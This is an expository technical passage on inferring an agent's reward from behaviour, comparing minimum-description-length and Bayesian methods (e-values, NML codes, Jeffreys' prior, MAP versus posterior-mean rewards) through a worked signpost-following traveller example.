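Vovk and Wang (2019) prove in *E-values* that the reciprocal of an e-value, capped at one, is always a valid p-value, and that no other general conversion from e-values to p-values does better. The proof of validity uses Markov's inequality, as in the Chernoff bound above. If the sceptic fixed β = ln 9 beforehand, 1/1,574 is a valid but cautious p-value for the traveller, about three times the exact one.

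The opposite conversion, from p-value to e-value, loses evidence. A calibrator is a decreasing function f that turns every valid p-value into a valid e-value. Vovk and Wang show that f is a calibrator exactly when its integral from 0 to 1 is at most one. Shafer and colleagues prove the equivalent result for the reciprocals of e-values, where a small value counts as evidence against the null hypothesis. The function 1/p is not a calibrator because its integral is infinite, which is the continuous counterpart of the sum that grows like ln N.

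One simple family of calibrators is κp^(κ−1), with κ between 0 and 1. In bits, it turns a fraction score g into

(1 − κ)g − log₂(1/κ).

This has the form of a Boltzmann saving, with the score g in place of the return and, in these units, 1 − κ in place of β. The second term accounts for the partition function. A learner that counts policies and then converts the result into a code with one of these calibrators gets a Boltzmann code for a new reward, which increases by one point each time the fraction halves.

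With κ = 0.5, the traveller's 12.28 bits become 5.14, and with κ = 0.1 they become 7.73. Choosing the best κ in hindsight gives 7.75 bits, but Vovk and Wang warn that this maximum is not a valid e-value, for the same reason that a saving at the best β is not a code length. They also average over all values of κ, which does give a valid e-value, and for the traveller it is 68, or 6.10 bits. On the scale they take from the statistician Harold Jeffreys, that is very strong evidence but below the 100 needed for "decisive". The normalised fraction score in the table is higher, at 9.27 bits, because it uses the actual number of routes and their ties. A general calibrator cannot use this information because it must also work for p-values that don't come from counting routes.

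Calibration reduces the score relatively little when the evidence is overwhelming. Shafer and colleagues simulated 10,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads about 63 per cent of the time, and tracked the ratio 3^k/2^t, where k is the number of heads in the first t tosses. It rose as high as 7.3 × 10^15 (52.7 bits) and ended at 2.2 (1.1 bits). The highest value so far exaggerates the evidence, although its reciprocal is a valid p-value. Applying the function 0.1y^0.9 to the peak corrects the exaggeration and gives 1.9 × 10^13 (44.1 bits).

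### Combining evidence and stopping early

The statistical results also explain why the two scores combine evidence differently. The product of independent e-values is an e-value, so savings can be added. If the traveller follows 18 of 20 signs on each of two journeys, the best-β saving is 21.24 bits, twice the saving for one journey. Adding the two fraction scores gives 24.56 bits, but ranking the combined record of 36 signs out of 40 gives 23.36. The product of two p-values is not in general a p-value, so the 24.56-bit total overstates the evidence.

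Multiplication remains valid even if someone decides to watch a second journey because the first looked promising. Ramdas and Wang call this optional continuation, and it is a common way to collect behavioural data. In their example, a record has seven heads in eight tosses and ends with five heads in a row. The p-value is 0.035 if the experimenter planned eight tosses, but 0.078 if the plan was to stop after five heads in a row. It depends on what else could have happened under the plan, which the person who receives the record may not know. The likelihood ratio of the three-in-four coin to the fair coin is 8.54 under either plan. A fraction score has the same weakness as the p-value if it ranks records that the observer chose when to end.

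Averaging e-values is also valid and corresponds to the mixture code. For β values of 0, 1, 2 and 4, the average e-value for the traveller's route is 508, a saving of 8.99 bits. The two-part code, which names the best β from this list, saved 8.57 bits.

Because e-values multiply, a single zero loses everything won so far. Ramdas and Wang therefore judge an e-value by its expected logarithm under the alternative hypothesis, which they call e-power. In coding terms, this is the average saving. For a traveller who follows each sign with a probability of 0.9, the bet with β = ln 9 has an e-power of 10.62 bits per journey. The contract for "at least 18 signs" pays 4,970 coins on 68 per cent of journeys and nothing on the rest, so its e-power is minus infinity. The contract is a good test for someone who will decide after watching one journey, but a poor way to encode a long record.

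### The order of policies and the size of differences

Whether the Boltzmann saving gains from its sensitivity to the distances between policies depends on how well the learner knows those distances.

Suppose a prize starts at £1 and doubles each time the traveller follows a sign. The traveller follows 18 of the 20 signs and finishes with £262,144, while a perfect route would have earned £1,048,576. If the traveller cares equally about each doubling, the signpost reward of one point per sign describes them well, and the best saving is still 10.62 bits. But a learner who writes the reward in pounds saves at most 4.12 bits. To match the traveller's winnings on average, the Boltzmann model has to predict that the traveller follows all 20 signs on about 24 per cent of journeys and behaves almost at random on most of the others. It gives only 0.3 per cent probability to following exactly 18, as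 the traveller did. The fraction score is 12.28 bits on either scale, because both scales rank the routes in the same order. The fraction score, which counts policies, is therefore safer when a learner can tell which outcomes an agent prefers but not by how much.

Suppose we want to know whether the traveller was after a special prize. One candidate goal is the ordinary signpost reward. The other also gives one point per sign but adds 1,000 points for following all 20. Both goals rank the routes identically, so the fraction score is 12.28 bits for each. The Boltzmann saving is at most 10.62 bits for the first goal and 0.09 bits for the second, because a traveller who wanted the 1,000 points and was careful enough to follow 18 signs would almost certainly have followed the remaining two. If the learner is right about the sizes of the rewards, this difference of more than ten bits is evidence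 for the first goal that the fraction score leaves out.

Normalisation doesn't change either result, because the two rewards in each pair have the same ties and therefore the same sum. Fitting β doesn't help with the prize in pounds either, because β only multiplies the reward by a constant, which can't convert pounds into doublings. The learner could include both scales as separate hypotheses, using one bit to specify the right one.

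### Goals that are either met or missed

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, study pass/fail goals, such as reaching a yellow tile while avoiding red ones. They give a reward of 1 to every trajectory that meets the goal and 0 to the rest. They then adjust β, which they call the rationality coefficient, until the model succeeds as often as the demonstrator did. The model's success rate rises with β, so a binary search can find this value. If the demonstrator always succeeds and the model can still fail at every finite β, the best β is infinite.

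Suppose a share q of policies is certain to meet the goal and the rest are certain to miss it. Under the policy-level code, Z(β) = 1 − q + qe^β, and a successful policy has

saving = −log₂[ q + (1 − q)e^(−β) ].

The saving is zero at β = 0 and approaches −log₂ q as β grows, where q is the probability that a random policy succeeds. The fraction score equals this limit at every β, because a fraction q of policies do at least as well as a successful one.

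About 2.07 per cent of routes follow at least 15 signs, so the fraction score for that goal is 5.59 bits. The traveller's saving is 1.39 bits at β = 1, 5.20 bits at β = 5 and 5.59 bits at β = 10. For rarer goals, β must be larger before the saving comes close to the fraction score. About one route in 2^190 opens the gate at the end of 200 junctions, and β must reach about 132 before the saving for that goal is within one bit of g.

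In betting terms, the limit is a contract that pays 1/q for success and nothing for failure. Vovk and Wang show that a calibrator can reach 1/p only with such all-or-nothing bets. A learner who commits to an infinite β in advance can therefore claim the full −log₂ q bits without normalisation, but a single failure would then take infinitely many bits to encode. Allowing for failure adds the same number of bits under either score. The Boltzmann model fits a failed policy best at β = 0, so its NML sum is 2 − q, as it is for the fraction, which adds at most one bit.

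When the environment involves chance, q can differ from the success rate of a traveller who chooses at random. Suppose the goal is to arrive, and the traveller can take a road that always gets there or a ferry that gets there half the time. A traveller who chooses at random arrives on 75 per cent of journeys, but only half of the deterministic policies are certain to arrive. For the policy of taking the road, the fraction score and the limit of the Boltzmann saving are both one bit, whereas minus the logarithm of the random traveller's success rate is only 0.42 bits. The success rate and q are equal when the environment is deterministic, as it is at the junctions.

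If the traveller follows at least 15 signs on all ten journeys, both scores are 55.9 bits. If the traveller follows fewer than 15 on one of the ten, the best β becomes finite and the scores differ again, at 47.1 bits for the fraction and 45.7 bits for the Boltzmann saving.

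## Where Bayesian and MDL selection of rewards agree

The Boltzmann saving leaves out the bits needed to state the reward. A two-part code includes these bits, and a Bayesian accounts for them through the prior, which makes some rewards less probable than others before the Bayesian sees any behaviour.

### Prior probabilities as reward lengths

Suppose a learner has a list of candidate rewards and a prefix code that states reward R in L(R) bits. If the prior probability of R is 2^(−L(R)), Bayes' rule makes its posterior probability, given behaviour D, proportional to 2^(−L(R)) P(D | R). Taking minus the base-2 logarithm gives

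−log₂ P(R | D) = L(R) − log₂ P(D | R) + constant.

The constant is the same for every reward, and the other two terms add up to the two-part description length. The reward with the shortest description therefore has the highest posterior probability, however little data there is. If one reward's description is d bits shorter than another's, the posterior odds in its favour are 2^d to 1.

This identity does not show that simple rewards are more probable. *Empirical Lossless Compression Bound of a Data Sequence* (Li, 2023) explains that every probability distribution corresponds to a prefix code and every prefix code to a distribution. A learner convinced that travellers love one particular winding route can give the reward favouring that route a one-bit codeword, and the result is a legitimate prior and code. The Kraft inequality allows at most 2^k rewards to have codewords of k bits or fewer,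 so most rewards on a long list must have long codewords, but the learner decides which ones.

The identity also applies only to rewards that one can list. If a weight varies continuously, every exact value has probability zero, so a Bayesian can maximise only the posterior density, whose peak depends on how the weight is parameterised. For the traveller who followed 18 of 20 signs, a uniform prior over the probability of following a sign gives a posterior that peaks at 0.9, or β = 2.20. Expressed as a density over β, the same posterior peaks at β = 1.85, where the probability is 0.86.

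Grünwald and Roos define an MDL estimator for continuous parameters that avoids this problem. It maximises P(D | θ) v(θ), where v is a "luckiness function", a non-negative weight on each parameter value that need not be a probability density. If v is a density, the estimator coincides with the Bayesian one. But a constant v gives 0.9 on either scale, because v weights each distribution directly, not each interval of the parameter. They treat the lasso, a regression method that penalises the absolute size of the coefficients, as an MDL estimator of this kind. The penalty on reward weights that Ziebart and colleagues mention for maximum-entropy IRL can be read the same way.

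### The three rewards compared

To compare the three rewards for the traveller's route, suppose for illustration that the signpost reward takes 6 bits to state, the constant reward 1 bit and the exact-route reward 26 bits (20 for the route and 6 for the kind of reward). These lengths use about half of what the Kraft inequality allows and leave the rest for other rewards. The behaviour lengths below are NML lengths, which include the bits that β adds. The figures from here to the end of the section are new calculations unless a source is named.

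| Reward | Bits to state the reward | Bits for the route | Total | Posterior probability among the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signpost | 6 | 11.25 | 17.25 | 93.0% |
| Constant | 1 | 20.00 | 21.00 | 6.9% |
| Exact route | 26 | 1.00 | 27.00 | 0.1% |

The signpost reward gives a total 3.75 bits shorter than the constant reward does, which corresponds to posterior odds of about 13 to 1 in its favour. The exact-route reward needs one bit for the route because β is free. If both sides agree in advance that the traveller never makes a mistake, the exact-route reward's total falls to 26 bits, which is still far too long for it to be selected.

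When β is free, each reward defines a family of distributions over routes. NML replaces the family with a single distribution, which can serve as the likelihood in Bayes' rule. Grünwald and Roos point out that if a Bayesian mixture replaces the family instead, MDL model selection is formally the same as the Bayes factor method, the standard Bayesian way to compare models.

If the signpost reward took 3 bits to describe instead of 6, the odds in its favour would be 108 to 1, and at 9 bits they would be less than 2 to 1. The two total description lengths would be equal at 9.75 bits, and at 12 bits the constant reward would be ahead by about 5 to 1. The route itself favours the signpost reward by 430 to 1, so a learner whose prior odds against that reward were more than 430 to 1 would still prefer the constant reward after seeing the route.

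The assumed lengths matter less as the number of journeys grows. If the traveller also follows 18 signs on a second journey, the signpost reward is selected as long as it takes less than about 20 bits to state. After ten such journeys, the limit is about 104 bits.

Repetition can also favour the exact-route reward. If the traveller ignores the same two signs on both journeys, the signpost total is 27.0 bits and the exact-route total is 27.3. After a third identical journey, the totals are 36.6 and 27.5, which favours the exact-route reward by about nine bits. This seems right, since someone who always ignores the same two signs probably has a fixed route. If the traveller instead ignores a different pair on the second journey, the exact-route total is 49.3 bits, well above the 41 bits for the constant reward.

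### Rewards with continuous weights

For a reward with adjustable weights, a two-part code has to round the weights before stating them. If the sender states the probability of following a sign to three decimal places, naming one of the 1,001 possible values takes almost 10 bits. The total, including the route, is then 19.3 bits, barely less than the 20 bits needed to send each turn as one bit. With only the nine values 0.1 to 0.9, the total is 12.55 bits. Twenty turns are too few to distinguish 0.900 from 0.901, so the extra decimal places are wasted.

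Grünwald makes this precise for a finite list of M distributions. Each distribution has some probability that data drawn from it will fit another one on the list better, and the NML sum equals M minus the total of these probabilities. For the nine coins and 20 tosses, the sum was 4.13, so the probabilities total 4.87, an average of about 0.54 per coin. With more tosses, they approach zero, the NML sum approaches 9, and the NML overhead approaches log₂ 9, the same 3.17 bits that the two-part code uses to name a coin.

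A continuous family contains infinitely many distributions, but a finite record can distinguish only some of them. For a well-behaved family with k parameters and n observations, the NML overhead in bits is approximately

(k/2) log₂(n/2π) + log₂ ∫ √det I(θ) dθ.

I(θ) is the Fisher information matrix, with entries E[−∂² ln P/∂θ_i ∂θ_j]. It measures how quickly the distribution changes as the parameters change. With n observations, one can distinguish parameter values about 1/√n apart. The number of distinguishable values per parameter therefore grows like √n, and specifying one takes about ½ log₂ n bits plus a constant. The integral gives more weight to regions where a small change in the parameters has a large effect on behaviour.

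If the only weight is on following signposts, and it may be positive or negative, the integral equals π. The overhead is then approximately ½ log₂ n + 0.33, or 2.49 bits for 20 turns, against an exact value of 2.65. For 100 turns the approximation gives 3.65 bits and the exact value is 3.72. (Grünwald's tutorial gives the constant as −2.67, which would make the overhead negative for 20 turns. It integrates the square root of θ(1 − θ) over θ, but θ(1 − θ) is the information about β, and the information about θ is its reciprocal.)

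### Why Jeffreys' prior matches NML

A Bayesian mixture averages the likelihood over the prior density w(θ). With plenty of data, the likelihood is close to a bell curve around the best-fitting value θ̂, with a width of about 1/√(nI) in the case of one parameter. The average is then roughly the height of the peak, times the prior density there, times the area under the curve. In bits, the mixture's overhead is

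(k/2) log₂(n/2π) + log₂ [ √det I(θ̂) / w(θ̂) ].

The first term is the same as for NML. The second depends on the best fit θ̂, because a prior that puts little density near θ̂ makes the code longer. Jeffreys' prior sets w(θ) equal to √det I(θ) divided by its integral. The ratio in the brackets is then the same for every θ̂ and equals the integral in the NML formula, so the two overheads agree. In effect, the prior spreads its probability evenly over the distributions that can be told apart using the data.

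Li proves both formulas for exponential families, in which the log-probability is a weighted sum of features minus a normaliser. Maximum-entropy IRL with a linear reward is an exponential family when the environment is deterministic. The next table gives code lengths in bits for four records, where β can be positive or negative. The uniform prior is over the probability of following a sign.

| Signs followed | NML | Jeffreys mixture | Uniform mixture |
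|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 12.03 | 11.91 | 11.96 |
| 180 of 200 | 98.00 | 97.95 | 98.03 |
| 20 of 20 | 2.65 | 3.00 | 4.39 |
| 200 of 200 | 4.20 | 4.65 | 7.65 |

The gap between NML and Jeffreys shrinks from 0.13 bits to 0.05 for the imperfect traveller, but grows towards half a bit for the perfect one. The proof of asymptotic agreement requires the best-fitting parameter to stay away from the edge of its range, and the perfect traveller's best-fitting β is infinite, which is at the edge. Half a bit rarely matters, but the uniform prior's code for 200 followed signs is 3.4 bits longer than the NML code, and this gap widens as the record grows.

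A Bayesian who restricts β to non-negative values and uses Jeffreys' prior needs 10.91 bits to encode the traveller's original route. The odds for signposts over the constant reward are then 17 to 1 instead of 13 to 1.

### What an extra weight must save

Adding a weight to a reward never worsens the fit, but it is worthwhile only if the better fit saves more bits than the weight adds to the code. With 100 observations, an extra weight must save about ½ log₂ 100 ≈ 3.3 bits, plus a constant that depends on the Fisher information. This threshold grows slowly, to about 5 bits plus the constant for 1,000 observations.

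Suppose the traveller makes five journeys, each past 12 left-pointing and 8 right-pointing signs, and ignores 10 of the 100 signs. A second weight would let the model follow left-pointing and right-pointing signs at different rates. The exact NML threshold for adding it is 2.76 bits, so the constant is −0.56. If seven of the ten ignored signs pointed right, the second weight saves 2.96 bits, just above the threshold, and MDL adds it. If six did, it saves only 1.30 bits, and MDL selects the simpler reward.

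These approximations require many more observations than parameters. Li tested them on a pseudo-random string of 3,000 bits by cutting it into words and fitting a frequency to each distinct word. Eight-bit words give 375 words, 196 of them distinct. With the fitted frequencies alone, the string falsely appears to compress to 92.9 per cent of its length. Adding ½ log₂ n bits per parameter gives 120.7 per cent, and the full formula gives 100.6 per cent, which is about right for a random string. With nine-bit words, 252 of the 333 words are distinct, and even the full formula gives 95.0 per cent, a saving of about 150 bits that should be impossible for a random string. A learner who fits a separate reward to every state and action from a short demonstration has much the same problem, with too few observations for the number of parameters.

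### Weights that never change behaviour

Rewards violate Li's assumption that different parameter values give different distributions. Adding one point to both turns at a junction changes two entries in the reward table but leaves the probability of every route the same. The derivative of the log-likelihood in that direction is therefore zero for any data, so the Fisher information in that direction is zero, and so is the determinant of the Fisher information matrix. The integral in the NML formula is then zero, its logarithm is minus infinity, and Jeffreys' prior becomes zero divided by zero.

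The exact NML code is unaffected because its sum depends only on which distributions the family contains. The approximation is wrong because it counts directions in the reward table instead of differences in behaviour. We can fix this by using parameters that correspond one-to-one with behaviours, such as the difference between the rewards for the two turns at each junction.

A full reward table at the junctions has 40 entries, but Cao and colleagues' method counts only the 20 identifiable differences as parameters. After ten journeys, adding ½ log₂ 200 bits for every entry lengthens the description by 153 bits, while adding it only for each identifiable difference lengthens it by 76 bits. The exact NML overhead is lower, at 44 bits, because each difference affects only ten of the 200 turns. The full formula accounts for this through the Fisher information and gives 40 bits.

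After a single journey, the exact overhead is 20 bits, because for each possible route there is a reward table that fits it perfectly. The total length is therefore 20 bits for every route, the same as with no reward.

In practice, many directions have a small effect on behaviour instead of none, such as the reward for a place the agent hardly ever reaches. Grünwald and Roos give an exact formula for linear regression with known noise and a bell-shaped luckiness function, which shows how such directions should count. With independent directions and the same spread τ for each, the overhead simplifies to

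½ Σ_j log₂(1 + τ² m_j),

where m_j is the information that the data carry about direction j, in units of the noise. With τ = 1, a direction with m_j = 100 adds 3.33 bits, one with m_j = 1 adds half a bit, and one with m_j = 0 adds nothing. The same formula should hold approximately for reward weights when the log-likelihood is close to quadratic around its peak. The effective number of parameters is then the number of directions about which the data say something substantial.

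The number of reward entries that count can rise when the learner also sees behaviour in another environment. Cao and colleagues showed that behaviour in two sufficiently different environments can identify the reward up to a constant. In this example, that would make 39 of the 40 entries count. Changing only the discount factor would not help at the junctions, because both turns lead to the same next state. The second environment would need turns that lead to different states.

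### Consistency

Andrew Barron and Thomas Cover proved in 1991 that if observations are independent draws from a distribution P on a finite or countable list, then with probability one the shortest two-part description selects P at every sample size beyond some point. The code lengths of the listed distributions must satisfy the Kraft inequality and stay fixed as data arrive.

We can compare P with every other distribution Q on the list at once by summing 2^(−L(Q)) Q(D)/P(D) over Q. If P is true, this sum tends to zero as the data accumulate. Once it stays below 2^(−L(P)), no other distribution can have a shorter total description than P.

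The theorem gives no bound on how long this takes, but the code lengths give a rough estimate. Suppose β is known to be ln 9 and a traveller follows 90 per cent of signs. The signpost reward then encodes the traveller's choices in 0.53 fewer bits per turn, on average, than the constant reward. It takes five more bits to state, so its total code length should become shorter after about ten turns. If the signpost reward took 30 bits to state, this would take about 55 turns.

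For IRL, the assumption that P is on the list requires the choice rule, the value of β and the model of the environment to be right, as well as the reward. A countable list can't contain every real value of β, but Barron and Cover also analyzed distributions that the list only approximates. The accuracy then depends on the smallest value of L(Q)/n + D(P‖Q) on the list, which is the best compromise between a short description and a close fit. This second result needs code lengths somewhat longer than the Kraft inequality requires. Grünwald and Roos report that later work extended the consistency and convergence results for two-part codes to MDL estimators in general.

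The assumption of independent draws fits a traveller who makes many separate journeys, but a single long trajectory can also be enough. Cao and colleagues observe that an entropy-maximising agent takes every action with positive probability, so if every state can be reached from every other, the agent takes every action in every state infinitely often, and the observed action frequencies in each state converge to the policy. This convergence isn't guaranteed if the trajectory ends or enters a region it can't leave.

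### Several rewards for the same behaviour

Barron and Cover's theorem identifies a distribution over behaviour. If several rewards on the list produce that distribution, they fit every possible record equally well, and their posterior odds always equal their prior odds. A two-part code always selects whichever of them has the shortest codeword. According to *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, the most a learner can do in this situation is converge to some reward that produces the observed policy.

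Duplicates can also distort the choice between behaviours when data are scarce. Suppose the list contains 32 versions of the signpost reward that differ only by a constant, and each takes 11 bits to state. The best of them has a total of 22.25 bits, so the constant reward is selected with 21. But together the 32 versions have a prior probability of 2^(−6), the same as the single 6-bit reward had, so the posterior odds for following signposts are still 13 to 1. The most probable reward therefore doesn't produce the most probable behaviour. A mixture code avoids this problem by adding the versions' probabilities, as does a list with one codeword for each behaviour.

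Which version of the reward the learner picks makes no difference when predicting the same traveller at the same junctions, but it can matter a great deal elsewhere. One version might give one point for following a sign and nothing for ignoring it, while another takes away one point for following and two for ignoring. If the traveller can also go straight home for zero points, the best plan is to keep travelling under the first version and to go home at once under the second. The learner could not tell which version is right from any number of journeys past the original 20 junctions.

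If the agent discounts future rewards exponentially, the ambiguity does not change which policy is best in the original environment, because rewards that produce the same entropy-regularised policy differ only by a term that shifts the value of every action in a state equally.

Even this can fail for other kinds of discounting. In an example from the paper on non-exponential discounting, a reward t steps away counts for 1/(1 + t) of its value. Buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefits afterwards have a reward of 30. Before buying, the agent values the whole plan at −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, which beats staying at home for 0. After buying, it values exercising at −16 + 15 = −1, so it goes home. The paper proves that for agents who discount in such ways, behaviour doesn't in general reveal enough about the reward to identify the correct optimal policy,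 even with unlimited data and the right model of how the agent chooses.

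## Where Bayesian and MDL selection of rewards diverge

The reward with the shortest two-part description is also the most probable one, but a Bayesian doesn't have to choose a single reward. Suppose the traveller comes to a fork with no signpost, and a learner must recommend road A or road B. Under one reward, road A is better, and the total description is 30 bits, including the traveller's record so far. Another 64 rewards have total descriptions of 34 bits each. Each of them gives a positive value to visiting a different shop, and all 64 shops are on road B.

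Two-part MDL picks the 30-bit reward and recommends A. Each shop reward has 1/16 of that reward's posterior probability, but the 64 shop rewards together have four times its probability. A Bayesian who averages over all the rewards therefore gives B a probability of 80 per cent.

### When many rewards agree

A defender of MDL can reply that the 64 rewards should share one codeword, like the duplicate signpost rewards in the previous section. Naming only "some shop on road B" and encoding the record with the average of the 64 rewards saves the six bits that identify a particular shop. The total falls to 28 bits, so MDL would recommend B.

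The coding theorem for Kolmogorov complexity makes this reply general. Many programs p, of length |p|, may output the same object x, and

K(x) ≤ −log₂ Σ_{p outputs x} 2^(−|p|) + c,

where c depends only on the programming language. If many programs together give x a large total weight, there must also be a single short program for x. A reward combined with a planning routine is a program that outputs a policy. If many rewards lead to the same policy, that policy therefore has a short description of its own, and MDL applied to policies will find it. But odds of four to one are worth only two bits, which c could easily exceed.

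The theorem helps less when the learner wants the reward itself. The 64 shop rewards are different objects, so their combined weight doesn't shorten the description of any one of them. Epstein and Levin's theorem does imply, up to some additional terms, that a set of rewards with a large total weight has a simple member. But that member could be a contrived reward for taking road B, which wouldn't help if the traveller's favourite shop moved to road A. Practical priors on rewards, such as a bell curve for each state, also aren't universal, so they may not contain a short codeword for what the 64 rewards have in common.

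### Acting on the average reward

Which road the Bayesian should recommend depends on how much each road is worth under each reward, as well as on the 80 per cent probability for B. Suppose road A is worth five points under the 30-bit reward and nothing under the others, while road B is worth one point under each shop reward and nothing under the 30-bit reward. A's expected value is 1 point and B's is 0.8, so the Bayesian should recommend A.

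Ramachandran and Amir prove that a learner can handle such cases by averaging the rewards and finding the optimal policy for the average. The value of a fixed policy is linear in the reward:

V^π(s, R) = w(s, π) · R,

where w(s, π) lists the expected discounted number of visits to each state. The expected value of π over the posterior is therefore w(s, π) · E[R], its value under the mean reward. The policy that is optimal for the mean reward has the highest expected value from every starting state. Its expected loss compared with the best policy in hindsight is then the smallest possible, because the hindsight value doesn't depend on π.

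The theorem is stated for every p-norm of the losses across starting states, but its proof works only when the losses are added. For a counterexample, take two equally probable rewards and two forks, each the start of a separate journey. At the first fork, going left loses 1 point under the first reward and going right loses 1.1 under the second. At the second fork, going left loses 1.1 under the first reward and going right loses 1 under the second. The best policy for the mean reward is to go left at the first fork and right at the second, which has an expected total loss of 1, against 1.05 for going left at both. If the learner instead takes the square root of the sum of squared losses, going left at both forks is better, with an expected loss of 0.74 against 1.

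A more practical difficulty is that averaging needs a common unit. If the learner fits β separately for each reward, multiplying all the shop rewards by ten leaves every code length unchanged, but it raises the average value of road B from 0.8 to 8 points and reverses the recommendation. Two-part MDL avoids this because rescaling a single reward never changes its optimal policy. A Bayesian can set a common unit by using one β for all rewards, but this assumes that a point has the same effect on behaviour whatever the traveller wants.

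Some Bayesians also prefer to select a single reward. In *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Choi and Kim argue for the most probable reward, known as the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. They point out that the posterior mean averages over infinitely many rewards that conflict with the expert's actions, so the mean may conflict with them too. In their example, a chain of five states, one action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other returns to the first state. The reward is 0.1 in the first state and 1 in the last, so the expert always tries to move right. The learner sees the expert's action in every state and has to infer only the two end rewards. The optimal policy under the MAP reward matches the expert's, but the optimal policy under the mean reward takes the other action in the first state.

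The example favours MAP, however. Choi and Kim's priors are bell curves centred on the true rewards, 0.1 and 1, but restricted to values between 0 and 1. A new calculation gives these truncated priors means of 0.47 and 0.54. Each prior therefore peaks at the true reward before the learner sees any behaviour, while its mean is far from it. With a uniform prior, which removes that advantage, MAP still reproduces the expert's policy, but the mean reward now recommends the wrong action in two states. This doesn't contradict Ramachandran and Amir's theorem, which concerns the loss averaged over the posterior on rewards, not the loss under one particular reward.

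Choi and Kim also compared MAP with the sampled posterior mean on 24 × 24 and 32 × 32 grids. With the correct Gaussian prior, MAP lost less value in all four comparisons, though three of the differences were small. With a uniform prior, MAP lost less in three comparisons and more in the fourth, where it lost 1.63 and the sampled mean lost 0.35. The sampled mean only approximates the true posterior mean, so some of its losses may be due to the sampler.

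For some rewards, averaging is awkward to define. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) infers reward machines, which are small finite-state machines whose rewards depend on what has happened so far. It uses MAP because it isn't clear what the average of several such machines would be. One can still average the returns that a policy gets under each machine, and Ramachandran and Amir's argument then applies. But a single machine that outputs the average reward has to track the state of every machine at once, which could take 3^10 = 59,049 states for ten machines with three states each.

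### Priors that change with the environment

Jeffreys' prior gives most weight to the values of β that behaviour can best distinguish, which depend on the environment. If β can't be negative and each followed sign is worth one point, the prior probability that β exceeds 1 is 69 per cent. This falls to 28 per cent if each followed sign is worth three points, because a smaller β is then enough to make behaviour nearly perfect.

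A subjective Bayesian will find it strange that Jeffreys' prior depends on how much the observations could reveal. How carefully the traveller chooses is a fact about the traveller, and a prior belief about it shouldn't change because the learner happens to watch junctions with higher stakes. Bayesian priors can use knowledge of the environment. Ramachandran and Amir suggest one prior for problems in which a few states are goals, and another for adventure games, where neighbouring states often have related rewards. But these priors depend on what the states are rather than on how much the learner could find out by observing.

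NML also depends on routes that the traveller could have taken but didn't. Suppose the second ignored sign was at junction 20. If the observer had planned to watch exactly 20 junctions, leaving β free adds 1.87 bits, as before. If the plan was to stop at the second ignored sign or at junction 20, whichever came first, the possible records are different, and leaving β free adds 1.58 bits. With the reward lengths from the previous section, the odds for the signpost reward over the constant reward rise from about 13:1 to about 16:1. If the plan was to watch until the second ignored sign, however long that took, the NML sum is infinite and the code doesn't exist. A Bayesian with a fixed prior reaches the same posterior under all three plans, because likelihood ratios don't depend on the plan.

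Under MDL, these weights aren't beliefs. With the first plan, the NML code length is guaranteed to be within 1.87 bits of the length under the best β in hindsight, whichever route the traveller takes. Because this guarantee covers every possible route, it has to depend on which routes are possible.

This is a good defence of NML for describing one record. It is less convincing for a learner that wants to use what it has learned about β in another environment, since the new environment would call for a different prior. If the learner knew about both environments in advance, it could treat them as one and build a single code. Otherwise a fixed prior is more suitable. A compromise is to choose the reward lengths subjectively and use NML only for β, which keeps the effect of the observer's plan to a fraction of a bit in the example with a limit of 20 junctions.

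### The scale on which a reward is written

As the previous section showed, the traveller's most probable β is 2.20 if the posterior density is over the probability θ of following a sign, and 1.85 if it is over β itself. The values differ because choosing the peak of a density amounts to using a grid with equal steps in that parameter. If each step in θ has width δ, the grid cell at θ has a prior probability of about w(θ)δ, and the learner picks the cell with the shortest total description. But equal steps in θ aren't equal in β, since a step of 0.01 in θ corresponds to 0.04 in β near θ = 0.5 and to 0.11 near θ = 0.9.

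A two-part code with a stated precision doesn't have this problem. Once the sender and receiver agree on a list of nine coins, the total for the traveller's route is 12.55 bits whether they label the coins by θ or by β. The choice of scale can still influence which values go on the list. With the earlier list of β values (0, 1, 2 and 4), the code selects β = 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88.

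One can also choose the steps by what the data can distinguish, which makes them proportional to 1/√(nI), where I is the Fisher information for one turn. The learner then maximises the likelihood multiplied by w/√I. With a uniform prior over θ, this gives

θ = 18.5/21 = 0.881, or β = 2.00,

and repeating the calculation on the β scale gives the same answer. Statisticians know this as the Wallace–Freeman estimator, from the minimum message length tradition.

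Whether MDL works can depend on how its code handles the precision of parameters. Grünwald and Langford's *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* describes a comparison by Kearns and colleagues in which two-part MDL performed badly. Viswanathan and colleagues traced the problem to a code for hypotheses that ignored the precision of their parameters, and MDL apparently did well after they changed the code.

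### When the model of behaviour is wrong

When no reward on the list is true, neither MDL nor Bayesian inference guarantees a good choice. Grünwald and Langford prove that two-part MDL, MAP and full Bayesian averaging can all keep making poor predictions in this case, however much data they receive. The advantage MDL seems to have is that its procedures keep a clear meaning even if none of the models is correct, which Grünwald presents in his 2007 book as one of the principle's attractions.

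Their hypotheses are rules that predict one of two labels, and they turn each rule into a distribution the same way as for the rain forecasters earlier. A reward for one specified turn at each junction gives a distribution of the same form, so the construction also applies to IRL.

A traveller walks a long road where every junction has a signpost and an endless numbered list of other marks, each pointing left or right. The traveller turns left and right equally often and follows the signpost 80 per cent of the time. At 30 per cent of the junctions, all the other marks point the way the traveller turns, and at the rest each of them points at random. In the long run, a reward for following any one of these marks predicts 65 per cent of the turns, so a reward for following the signpost is clearly better.

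With the best β, the signpost reward needs 0.722 bits per junction. But after n junctions, one of roughly the first 2^(0.7n) marks has probably matched every turn by chance. If the code for mark number k takes little more than log₂ k bits, specifying that mark takes about 0.7n bits, and encoding the turns then takes almost none. This total is shorter than the signpost reward's 0.722n bits. The mark soon fails to match a turn, but by then another mark has matched every turn so far. MDL therefore keeps selecting rewards that predict only 65 per cent of later turns.

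Barron and Cover's consistency theorem doesn't prevent this, because it assumes that the true distribution is on the list. Here the traveller's turn is certain whenever all the other marks agree, and no reward on the list can express that. In a variation by Grünwald and Langford, the signpost is wrong only at junctions where the other marks are random. The signpost reward is then the best possible rule for predicting turns. The only mistake is assuming the same error rate everywhere, which in IRL means a constant β, and that is enough to cause the failure.

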